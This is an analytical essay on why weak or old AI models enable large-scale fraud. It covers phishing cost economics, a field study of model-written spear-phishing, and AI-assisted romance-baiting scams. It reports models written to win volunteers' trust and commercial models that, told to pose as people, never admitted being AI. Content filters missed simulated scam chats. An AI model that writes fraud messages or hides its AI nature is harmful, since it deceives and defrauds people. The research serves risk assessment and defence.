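# Why modestly capable AI can cause large harm in the hands of malicious people

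## The claim and the terms it needs

Misuse of AI is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Fraudsters use chatbots to write letters that appear to come from a bank, governments use face recognition on street cameras to track their critics, and propagandists fill social media with fake supporters. Even modestly capable systems can cause large harm when misused, so the most capable systems are not the only ones to worry about.

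The claim is that a malicious person can do large harm with a model that is weak by current standards. The harm depends not only on the model's skill but also on how often the person can try, how much of the work people do by hand, how well prepared the victims are, and who bears the consequences of the model's mistakes. A better model usually makes fraud more effective, but a weak model is not necessarily harmless.

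### What a model is

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. A chatbot that drafts a complaint to a landlord runs on a language model. The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output.

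Most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections in the model's network. A developer that publishes the weights for download has released an open-weight model, and can't control who uses it or how they change it. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, which the developer can refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where no one monitors them. These differences matter for misuse even though the best open-weight models lag somewhat behind the best closed ones.

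Developers train a model in stages. The first stage is long and expensive, and gives the model a general command of language. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and developers use it to make the model helpful and to make it refuse criminal requests. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples. A person who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, using examples the developer would never have chosen.

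### The argument in 2018

The claim dates back to at least February 2018, when 26 researchers predicted that AI would lower the cost of attacks that people already knew how to carry out. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), starts from two properties of AI systems, efficiency and scalability. A system is "efficient" if, after training, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could. It is "scalable" if more computing power, or more copies of the system, would let it complete the task many more times. For example, once a face recognition system works, a user can apply it to many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human analysts. Neither definition requires the system to do the task better than a person, and the report lists the ability to exceed human performance as a separate property.

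Brundage and colleagues argued that efficiency and scale widen the threat. As cheap systems spread, more people can afford a given attack, and those who could already afford it can carry it out more often. Attackers can also find it worthwhile to target victims they would earlier have passed over. The researchers also argued that when software communicates with the victim, the attacker gains anonymity and distance, and some people may do at a distance what they would not do face to face.

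Brundage and colleagues' main illustration was phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to extract money or information. Generic phishing sends the same text to everybody and is profitable even at very low success rates because it reaches so many people. Spear phishing, which uses a message written for one particular recipient, works better but takes skilled labour, because the attacker must pick a valuable target, research that person's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. Attackers therefore had to choose between reach and effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues argued that this trade-off becomes less severe if software takes over some of the research and writing. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. A program that does only part of the job, and does it only passably, already reduces the skilled labour an attack takes.

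In 2018 this claim was a forecast. Brundage and colleagues could cite demonstrations by security researchers, including an automated system from the company ZeroFox that wrote tailored tweets and got many recipients to click on a link. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they noted that outsiders would find it hard to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. Eight years later Bengio and colleagues could cite well-documented cases of scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but they found that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The forecast was right that malicious use would grow, but the limited data make it hard to check by how much.

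The argument from cost has two limits. First, cheap repetition also helps defenders. A single spam filter protects a vast number of people and improves with the data they supply. Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Second, they predicted attacks that no human team could manage, such as steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Those attacks depend heavily on the system's ability, and the argument from cost does not show that a weak system would be enough.

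### Three meanings of "modest"

Researchers have drawn conclusions about weak AI from quite different models, and a finding about one kind need not hold for another.

A model can be modest because it is small. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, sets the limit for a small model at 30 billion parameters. People can increasingly run models of that size on inexpensive hardware by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Puri collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power that small models would need to produce the text, sound and pictures used in past cases of disinformation, spear phishing, voice cloning and faked images. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost some thousands of dollars on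 eBay, would be enough for even the highest estimate. This is good evidence that such campaigns are affordable, but weaker evidence that they would succeed, because the calculation assumes that a small model's output is convincing enough, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved.

A model can also be modest because it is old. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, for about a year. No model since has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Few experiments with human participants go from design to publication in seven weeks, so most published findings on misuse concern a model that is already out of date by the time they are published.

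Finally, a large, new model can still be worse at the task than a skilled human. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, although two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, head the index. If "modest" meant only this, even the best models in the world would count as modest at some tasks, and the claim would be much less surprising.

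A model can be modest in one of these ways and not in another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 115 to both Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, which is two years older and has 540 billion. The two are about equally capable, but only Llama fits on a laptop. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 is old by now, but in an experiment Puri cites, its spear-phishing emails persuaded people as well as those of human experts. Puri counts the experiment as evidence about small models because several open models of at most about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking. Their place in a general ranking is some reason to expect good phishing emails from those models, but it doesn't replace testing them.

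The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of those in most studies of misuse, where the models typically score between about 115 (Llama 3.1-8B) and 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, and the two leaders in Hong's test have since passed it. The units are arbitrary, but the 36-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

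### Two meanings of "large harm"

Harm can be large because many small losses add up, or because a single event is catastrophic. Brundage and colleagues imagined ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that forces tens of millions of people to pay 300 euros each. Few of those payments would ruin anyone, but ten million of them total three billion euros. An epidemic that someone starts with an engineered virus would be an example of a single catastrophic event.

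Severity is how much damage a single successful act does. A stolen bicycle is an act of low severity, a burnt-down house one of high severity. For harms that add up, the expected total of a campaign is

H = N × p × s

where N is the number of attempts, p the chance that any one of them succeeds, and s the severity of a success. Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages, one in a thousand works, and each success costs the victim 500 dollars. The total is 50,000 dollars. Now suppose the fraudster switches to a clumsier but cheaper method that halves the success rate and doubles the number of messages. The total stays the same. A model's skill bears mainly on p, and its price mainly on N, which is why a weak and cheap model can match a strong and expensive one.

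The formula is crude and leaves out harms that do not come in separate units. For example, people who know that cameras can recognise them may stay away from a demonstration long before the police arrest anyone. The formula also shows why evidence that weak models suffice for fraud is not evidence that they suffice for a catastrophe such as an epidemic. In a catastrophe, s is enormous, but p depends on a chain of difficult steps that must all succeed. If the attacker cannot manage one of those steps alone and the model cannot help with it, p stays near zero, and asking the model a million times changes little.

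Accumulated losses do reach catastrophic sums of money. The FBI put 2023 losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier, at $2.9 billion. Puri cites this figure as a sign of AI's growing part in crime, but criminals ran such frauds before they had language models, and the total doesn't separate out the losses AI caused.

### What AI adds

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it, or than with an older one. If one group of amateur bakers gets a chatbot and a similar group gets only a search engine, the uplift is the difference in how good their cakes are. Its size depends on the comparison, and it would be larger if the second group had no help at all.

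Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. For example, one more video on picking locks adds little risk when hundreds are already online. The concept is useful, but a developer who shows that a model's marginal risk is low has not shown whether the total risk is low. If older open-weight models already write adequate scam messages, a new model may add almost no risk of scams while the total risk remains high.

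A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks typically tie safeguards to thresholds that the company has set in advance. Weak models fall below a high threshold, and whether that is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose. A rule meant to prevent catastrophes may reasonably exclude a model that helps only with petty fraud.

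Autonomy risk is the risk of harm from an AI system acting on its own in ways nobody intended, up to humans losing control of it. A minor example is an AI assistant that deletes an email from the tax office when asked to tidy an inbox. In misuse, a person supplies the bad intention and can also make up for the model's weaknesses. A system acting on its own has to manage without that help, which is one reason to expect serious misuse before loss of control.

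Whether the claim holds, and how far, depends on the answers to several questions. How low can the success rate of a phishing campaign fall before it stops being profitable? Which parts of a scam do human criminals still have to do themselves? Do larger models change more minds than small ones, and does a large volume of messages change any? Why would a government keep a surveillance system that often makes mistakes? Does the reasoning apply to computer break-ins and biology, where a near miss may achieve nothing? Does loss of control require more capability than misuse? If weak models matter, which of them do current thresholds cover, what should evaluators measure, and where would effort do the most good?

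## How cheap attempts make up for low success rates in phishing

Most phishing emails fail because the recipient deletes them or notices that something is wrong after clicking the link. The sender can still make money if each attempt costs very little, and language models have made even personalized emails cheap to write. The models that researchers have tested for this are small or old, and in the largest experiment they did worse than a skilled human.

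### The attacker's profit

An attacker who sends one kind of email to many people can expect a profit of

N(pV − c)

N is the number of attempts and p is their success rate, as in the formula for total harm. V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of one attempt. V can be much smaller than the victim's loss. For example, a thief may sell a stolen password for a few dollars to someone who then empties the account.

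The campaign makes money only if pV is greater than c. If emails lose money on average, sending more of them increases the loss, so an attacker can accept a low success rate only if c is low too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) uses an industry estimate of $136 per success. At that value, an attacker who spends $2.33 on each email (seven minutes of skilled labour at $20 an hour) needs at least one success in 58 emails to make money. If software produces each email for three cents, one success in about 4,500 is enough.

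Before language models could write such emails, Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, used this kind of accounting to explain why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. Herley called an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets. Generic phishing is scalable, but spear phishing was not, because it required research and writing for each target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who targets people individually must pick victims of above-average value, which is possible only if that value is visible and concentrated in a few people.

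Viable victims are hard to pick out. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a certain fraud and has money the attacker could reach. By Herley's method, an attacker who needs one success in 58 attempts must find an outward sign, such as an occupation or an address, that is about 170 times as common among these people as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, by Herley's figures. If each attempt is a three-cent email, the sign needs to be only about twice as common. Cheap attempts therefore spare the attacker most of the work of choosing targets and, as Brundage and colleagues predicted, expose people whom nobody would have bothered to target before.

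### From cost estimates to a field experiment

By 2023 researchers knew roughly how much a model-written email cost, but not how often it worked. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) generated personal emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament but sent none of them. Each email cost less than a cent with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared the attacker's time with the likely revenue, and concluded that automated research on victims would make a personal email about as cheap as a generic one. In the finished version of that study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 112 volunteers. They found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in GPT-4's emails, compared with 19% to 28% for generic emails and 69%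 to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole workplace instead of volunteers: the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The university runs regular phishing training and let the researchers build the experiment into it. A web search on each email address found public information about 4,010 employees. Of these, 3,310 received a personalized email written by a language model, 100 received one written by a human expert, and 600 received a generic email for comparison. The other 3,731 employees also received generic emails.

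The personal emails came from open-weight models running on a single data-centre graphics card. A model with 3 billion parameters picked out facts about each person from up to five web pages. Models with 14 billion parameters then wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender from a prepared list and composed the email, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. This took about 45 seconds per person. The 4,010 emails cost about $120, or three cents each, including $20 for searches and assuming the card rents for $2 an hour. The human expert, a senior security researcher, spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing.

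Recipients clicked on the link in 10.0% of the model's personalized emails and 24.2% of the expert's. Generic emails got fewer clicks, with 4.1% for a password warning from a human-written template and 3.7% for a survey invitation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A small model given information about the recipient thus got more clicks than a stronger model given none, although the emails also differed in subject.

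Knowing a great deal about the recipient didn't increase clicks further. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of model-written emails into three groups by the length of their profiles. The groups with short and medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the emails, while the group with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be warier, but they were not significantly less likely than others to click on generic emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) says that a message's apparent legitimacy also depends on the supposed sender and on whether the request fits workplace norms. Extra biographical detail doesn't guarantee that the sender will seem legitimate or that the request will fit.

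### What a click has to be worth

We can compare the three methods by supposing that an attacker uses each one on all 4,010 people with public information. Skilled labour costs $20 an hour, and generic emails cost practically nothing. The experiment counted clicks, so a click counts as a success here, and V is the average value of a click, including the many that lead to nothing.

| Method | Clicks | Cost | Profit if a click is worth $0.30 | Profit at $3.20 | Profit at $30 |
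|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 164 | about $0 | $49 | $525 | $4,920 |
| Personal email by a model | 401 | $120 | $0 | $1,163 | $11,910 |
| Personal email by an expert | 970 | $9,357 | −$9,066 | −$6,253 | $19,743 |

The model's personal emails get 237 more clicks than generic ones for $120, so each extra click costs about $0.51. The expert gets another 569 clicks for a further $9,237, or about $16 each. The attacker does best with generic emails if a click is worth less than $0.51, with the model's emails if it is worth between $0.51 and $16, and with the expert's if it is worth more. The expert's work would take almost 12 full working weeks.

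Many ordinary frauds may fall in this range. Heiding and colleagues multiply their $136 by the share of clicks that lead to a payment. There is no good estimate of that share for phishing, so they use figures from legitimate online marketing, which run from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. A click is then worth $0.82 at the lowest rate, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the highest. They acknowledge that phishing may differ a good deal from legitimate marketing. But the range is wide enough that the estimate could be off by a factor of several and phishing with the model would often still be profitable.

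Attackers still use skilled people when one victim is worth a lot, such as an employee who can approve large transfers. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 attack on John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as a case where the attackers wanted disruption and had no reason to save half an hour of a writer's time.

Some attackers need only one success, for instance to get into an organisation's network. If each of N recipients clicks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 recipients, that chance is 87% for generic emails with a 4% click rate and 99.5% for the model's personal emails with a 10% click rate. The expert's higher click rate can add at most half a percentage point to the latter. A click is only the start of a break-in, and the later steps may fail.

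The upper boundary of $16 is the less certain of the two. It depends on one expert, whose 99 delivered emails drew 24 clicks. With so few emails, the expert's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, which would put the boundary anywhere from about $33 down to $10. The boundary also depends on wages. At the $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues take as the global average, the expert's extra clicks would cost only $1.64 each, and the model would have a much narrower advantage, if anyone that skilled would work for so little. The boundary should rise over time because, as *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) puts it, "humans do not get cheaper over time, language models do". The same paper judged its own, more elaborate attacks to be probably still too expensive to make a profit.

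The three-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues put 260 hours into theirs, which they value at $16,120. That would add about $4 per email over 4,010 emails, making the expert cheaper, but less than two cents per email over a million. In their calculation, which uses the median marketing rate and a 54% click rate, the software breaks even after 9,878 targets. With the German click rate of 10% and everything else the same, it would take about 69,000. An attacker who has to build the tool therefore needs a very large number of targets, unlike one who can buy or copy it. Czybik and colleagues consider their method straightforward to implement, but they have kept the code private.

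### How the design affects the figures

A week before the first email, the university told its staff that phishing training was under way and that they should delete suspicious messages. Czybik and colleagues therefore treat their click rates as a lower bound. But the notice could have exaggerated the advantage of personalisation if it protected people better against generic emails, which look like earlier exercises, than against personal ones. The password warning, for example, closely resembled messages from the university's previous training. *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, therefore goes too far in suggesting that the true effect of personalisation is also larger than measured.

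On the other hand, the university had put the sending server on its list of approved senders, so the emails got past the spam filter more easily than a criminal's would. It is unclear how many a normal filter would have stopped. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to their attacks, but add that it could have caught many more once it had learned the invented senders' names.

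The comparison with generic emails needs two corrections. The model's 10.0% click rate is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the model's rate is only slightly higher, at 10.4%. More importantly, most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked less. Among people with public information, 600 generic emails got 32 clicks, or 5.3% of those sent. Personalisation therefore nearly doubled the click rate, whereas Czybik and colleagues write that it "almost triples". With this correction, an extra click costs about $0.65 instead of $0.51, which is still below the lowest of the three values for a click.

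The models were also slightly more capable than their size suggests. In early tests, small models often wrote badly structured emails. Czybik and colleagues fine-tuned the email-writing model on profiles and matching phishing emails that GPT-4o had invented. Their result is good evidence of what a small model can do after learning from a stronger one, but much weaker evidence of what it can do alone. The difference may matter little to a persistent attacker, who has to do the fine-tuning only once.

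Finally, a click does not necessarily lead to a loss. The links in the experiment led to a page about phishing, so it did not measure how many people would have entered a password. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, since security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, draws on 2.47 million simulated attacks to argue that organisations should also measure how many people give away their credentials and how many report the email. A thief who steals a password still has to turn it into money. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on, and that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the sums in the accounts.

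### Why a smaller experiment found much higher rates

Heiding and colleagues recorded click rates several times higher. They divided 101 people into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for a generic email and 54% for an email by human experts. It was also 54% for emails that software researched, wrote and sent by itself, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer, and 56% when humans could correct the software's work.

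Much of the difference comes from who received the emails. One group consisted of volunteers, mostly students and researchers, who had signed up for a $5 gift card or a donation. They expected "targeted marketing emails" and had told the study team where they worked or studied and in what field. The software could therefore find the right person easily, and many recipients had reason to be interested in the research opportunities the emails offered. The employees in Braunschweig included technicians and administrators, had given no such information, and knew that phishing emails might be coming.

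The generic emails give a rough idea of how much the setting matters. They got about three times as many clicks from the volunteers as from the German employees, although no language model had personalised them in either case. For the emails that models did personalise, the ratio was more than five. If the setting tripled every rate, Claude's greater skill, the better information about the targets, and chance would together explain the remaining factor of less than two. Chance alone could explain a good deal of it, because in a group of 25 a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

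The two 54% figures compare different kinds of email. The experts wrote a single email about an interdisciplinary project, which everyone in their group received, whereas the software wrote a separate email for each person, so the equal figures don't show that the model had caught up with human experts. In Braunschweig, where the human also wrote to each person separately, the human did more than twice as well as the model. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports a different result from Brigham Young University in Utah, where people fell for AI-generated scams more often than for human-written ones. Whether the human or the model does better evidently depends on the model and on how much effort the human makes.

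Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. To calculate hourly profit, they count 15 minutes of labour for every generic email and 30 minutes for every expert-written one, as if the sender had to write each recipient's email from scratch. A fraudster writes a generic email once and sends it to thousands, so the older methods are more profitable than these estimates suggest and the advantage of AI is smaller. Their comparison of fully automated AI emails with human-corrected ones is more convincing. Human corrections increased the time per email from one minute to more than four and raised the click rate by at most two percentage points, so the fully automated emails earned more per hour under every assumption the researchers tried.

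### The limits of repetition

In practice, N and p are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. A university has a limited number of employees, and in Braunschweig the search found no information for personalising messages to almost half of them. An attacker who has written to the other half must find another institution or try the same people again. By then some of them have discussed the messages with each other, and the administrators may have blocked the sender.

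People also seem to have become warier. In 2024 the university's own generic test emails got click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other employees, compared with about 4% in the later experiment. Holidays and abandoned accounts may explain part of the fall. If the fall is real, training has made people less likely to click on generic emails, but personal ones still got a click rate of 10%.

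In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Herley and Florêncio compared phishing to fishing in open waters, where each boat takes fish that the others could have caught. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and a victim who has lost money once guards the rest more carefully. As long as phishing pays better than other work, more people take it up, until the average phisher earns no more than they would elsewhere. A large volume of phishing emails would then be a sign of poor returns. Herley and Florêncio concluded that cheaper methods reduce the total that phishers steal, because those methods attract still more competitors.

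Cheaper attempts reduce total theft only where phishing is already so crowded that additional work takes more from other phishers than it brings in. Suppose that phishers who together put in E units of work steal E(10 − E) in total, so that each unit brings in 10 − E. Newcomers arrive until a unit brings in only what it costs. If a unit costs 4, E reaches 6 and the total is 24. If automation then cuts the cost to 2, E rises to 8 and the total falls to 16. But if the cost instead falls from 8 to 6, E rises from 2 to 4 and the total rises from 16 to 24.

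This argument may well have been true of generic phishing in 2008, but it is less likely to be true of personal phishing now. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but has a part in 66% of data breaches, which suggests that phishers have not run out of victims. Personal emails also fool people who would have ignored a generic one, so there are more potential victims. The argument is a better reason to expect that individual phishers' profits won't last. Heiding and colleagues likewise say that the large profits they describe may last only until people adapt.

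Models can also make filtering cheap for defenders. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it recognised about 97% of the phishing emails without raising a false alarm. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, far too high for an ordinary inbox. They estimate that newer models could screen 1,000 emails for between $3 and $9. If about one email in a hundred is phishing, as they assume, the defender pays at least 30 cents for each phishing email screened, ten times what the attacker in Braunschweig would have paid to produce it. Filtering can still be worth the money, because the losses it prevents may be much larger.

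Other defences reduce the value of a click. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor login for all critical services. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone doesn't open the account, but it doesn't stop an email from persuading a clerk to pay a false invoice. Defences that reduce the value of a click make expensive attacks unprofitable first. The expert's emails lose money once a click is worth less than about $9.60, whereas the model's emails break even at 30 cents. If a click is now worth $3.20, defences would have to prevent about nine in ten of the resulting payments before the model's emails became unprofitable. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* says that AI has made phishing more effective and more widespread, but that the familiar defences are still very helpful.

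## How human criminals fill the gaps in AI-run scams

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans more than any other online fraud in 2025. It usually takes a long conversation, whereas a phishing email can succeed with one click. Criminals win the victim's confidence and then recommend an investment that doesn't exist. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion this way, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI attributes most of these scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour.

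Language models now write some of the messages, and people do the rest of the work. The models are modest in that they are old by the standards of late 2026 and the criminals don't trust them with the stage that takes the most skill.

### Who does what

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) studies romance baiting, a version of this fraud in which the criminal poses as a possible partner or close friend. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking victims, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

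The scam has three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. First, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, to find people who have money and keep replying. They then chat with the promising ones every day for weeks or months, and occasionally mention how well their own investments are doing. Finally, the victim puts money into a fake trading platform, sees invented profits and invests more. If the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent fees and technical errors.

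Low-level workers handle the first two stages. Once the victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers, and one recalled that after a victim agreed to invest, "my manager took over the account".

The researchers worked out the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using data that its personnel staff confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, contacted victims and built trust with them. The other 13% included managers, money launderers and technology staff, so fewer than 13% talked victims into paying. Other divisions may be staffed differently.

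This division of labour suits a mediocre worker, human or machine. Suppose a gang writes to 100,000 strangers, of whom 1,000 keep chatting and 50 come to trust the sender. A clumsy first message loses one stranger, whom the gang can easily replace, but a clumsy reply in the last stage can waste weeks of work and lose a very large sum. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary programme Frontline, describes a widower who lost $800,000 within months to a woman who did not exist. The gang therefore needs skilled people only for the 50 conversations in the last stage.

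Insiders gave similar reasons for keeping people in charge of the money. In the last stage, scammers have to improvise, read the victim's emotions and answer objections immediately, while also running the fake platform. The insiders considered this stage too important to leave to a program.

### What the models do now

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers copied messages into it to translate them, polish the tone of a draft, or get suggested replies based on the conversation, then pasted the results back into the chat. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Translation is easy for a language model, but it lets a gang use the same workers against victims in many more countries.

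Evidence from the scammers' side supports this. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that the company banned. The operators' main language seems to have been Chinese. They sometimes asked for replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman, but mostly they had the model translate ongoing chats into or out of Japanese and English. Many attempts failed, and some targets called the conversation a scam or asked to be left alone. Other chats mentioned individual transfers of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had sent the money.

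Gressel and colleagues heard of programs that sent the first greetings and of small trials in which one worker used a model to keep several chats going. They heard of no gang that had automated the whole second stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour still cost less than paying a developer for automated access to a model. In phishing, the model saved money by replacing skilled workers paid $20 an hour. Scam compounds, by contrast, hold their workers by force and often in debt, and a conversation that lasts for weeks needs far more text than one email.

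The researchers expect this obstacle to disappear as models become cheaper and police raids make large compounds harder to run. The prediction about raids is less convincing than the one about models. Authorities destroyed much of the Myanmar compound whose scammers took the widower's money, but Fortune reports that many of the operations moved and new sites opened immediately.

### A week-long test of trust

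Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the second stage alone. They recruited volunteers from a university and its networks. The 22 who completed the experiment believed they were getting to know two people on WhatsApp, and chatted with each for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a program. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' manuals, but left out the romance.

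Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the program's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised earlier chats and replaced Claude during outages. Ordinary software hid some of the models' weaknesses by delaying replies, breaking up long ones and adding typos. When the program forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, its messages blamed a bad memory, and the volunteers accepted the excuse.

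At the end of the week, the volunteers rated the program as more trustworthy than the person (p = 0.007). If people in general trusted both equally, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about seven of every 1,000 such experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. On two other measures, including the partner's reliability, the program's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

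On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one request. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's and none only to the human's. A split that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, the figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool.

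The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as a routine work duty. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and stronger motives, and would probably do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model from early 2025 can win people's trust over a week, but weak evidence that it does this better than a professional. Part of the model's advantage may have come from attention rather than skill. The volunteers sent it most of their messages, and one praised it as a very good listener, whereas a worker with dozens of chats open can't give each victim that much time.

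The setting made the program's task easier in some ways. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment did not measure how many strangers would have answered a first message or kept chatting for a week unprompted. Ten of the 32 people who started dropped out, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the chats. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. When the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may have noticed oddities all along and had no reason to act on them. If so, a warning beforehand could have protected many of them.

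Asking the chat partner directly whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers instructed three commercial models to pose as a person, then asked each model five such questions, 20 times each. None disclosed that it was an AI. Three commercial content filters correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, because the chats look like friendly conversation.

### Why a scammer might tell an unbelievable story

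In a scam that depends on conversation, the first message takes little effort, but each reply starts work that may lead nowhere. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why many scam emails promise West African riches in a story that most readers find comical, when a more believable story would surely get more replies. Herley argues that the absurd story saves labour because it puts off sceptical people, who would take up the scammer's time and never pay, and leaves mostly those who are likely to believe the rest.

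As with phishing emails, talking to everyone who replies is profitable only if the average reply brings in more than it costs. Suppose each victim pays $1,000 and each conversation costs $40 in labour. At least 4% of those who reply must then pay for the scammer to break even. Suppose also that a million emails telling a believable story draw 1,000 replies, 2% of which lead to a payment, while a million telling an absurd story draw only 50 replies, 20% of which do.

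| | Believable story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 20 | 10 |
| Profit at $40 per conversation | −$20,000 | $8,000 |
| Profit at $1 per conversation | $19,000 | $9,950 |
| Profit at $1, if only half as many pay | $9,000 | $4,950 |

With human labour, only the absurd story makes money. If a model handles each conversation for a dollar, the believable story becomes the better choice, and twice as many people lose money. In this example, the believable story becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $10.50. In the last row, the model persuades only half as many people as a human would, but the believable story still brings in slightly more with the model than the absurd one does with a human.

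Herley deduced his explanation from scammers' costs, and some scammers may instead be copying letters that have worked before. But scammers do need to avoid spending time on people who won't pay, and romance-baiting gangs do this differently. Their workers ask early on about a person's job, family and investment experience, and drop anyone who has little money or keeps expressing doubts. If a model took over the chats, the gang would have less reason to drop people early, and those with small savings could become targets, as they are in cheap phishing.

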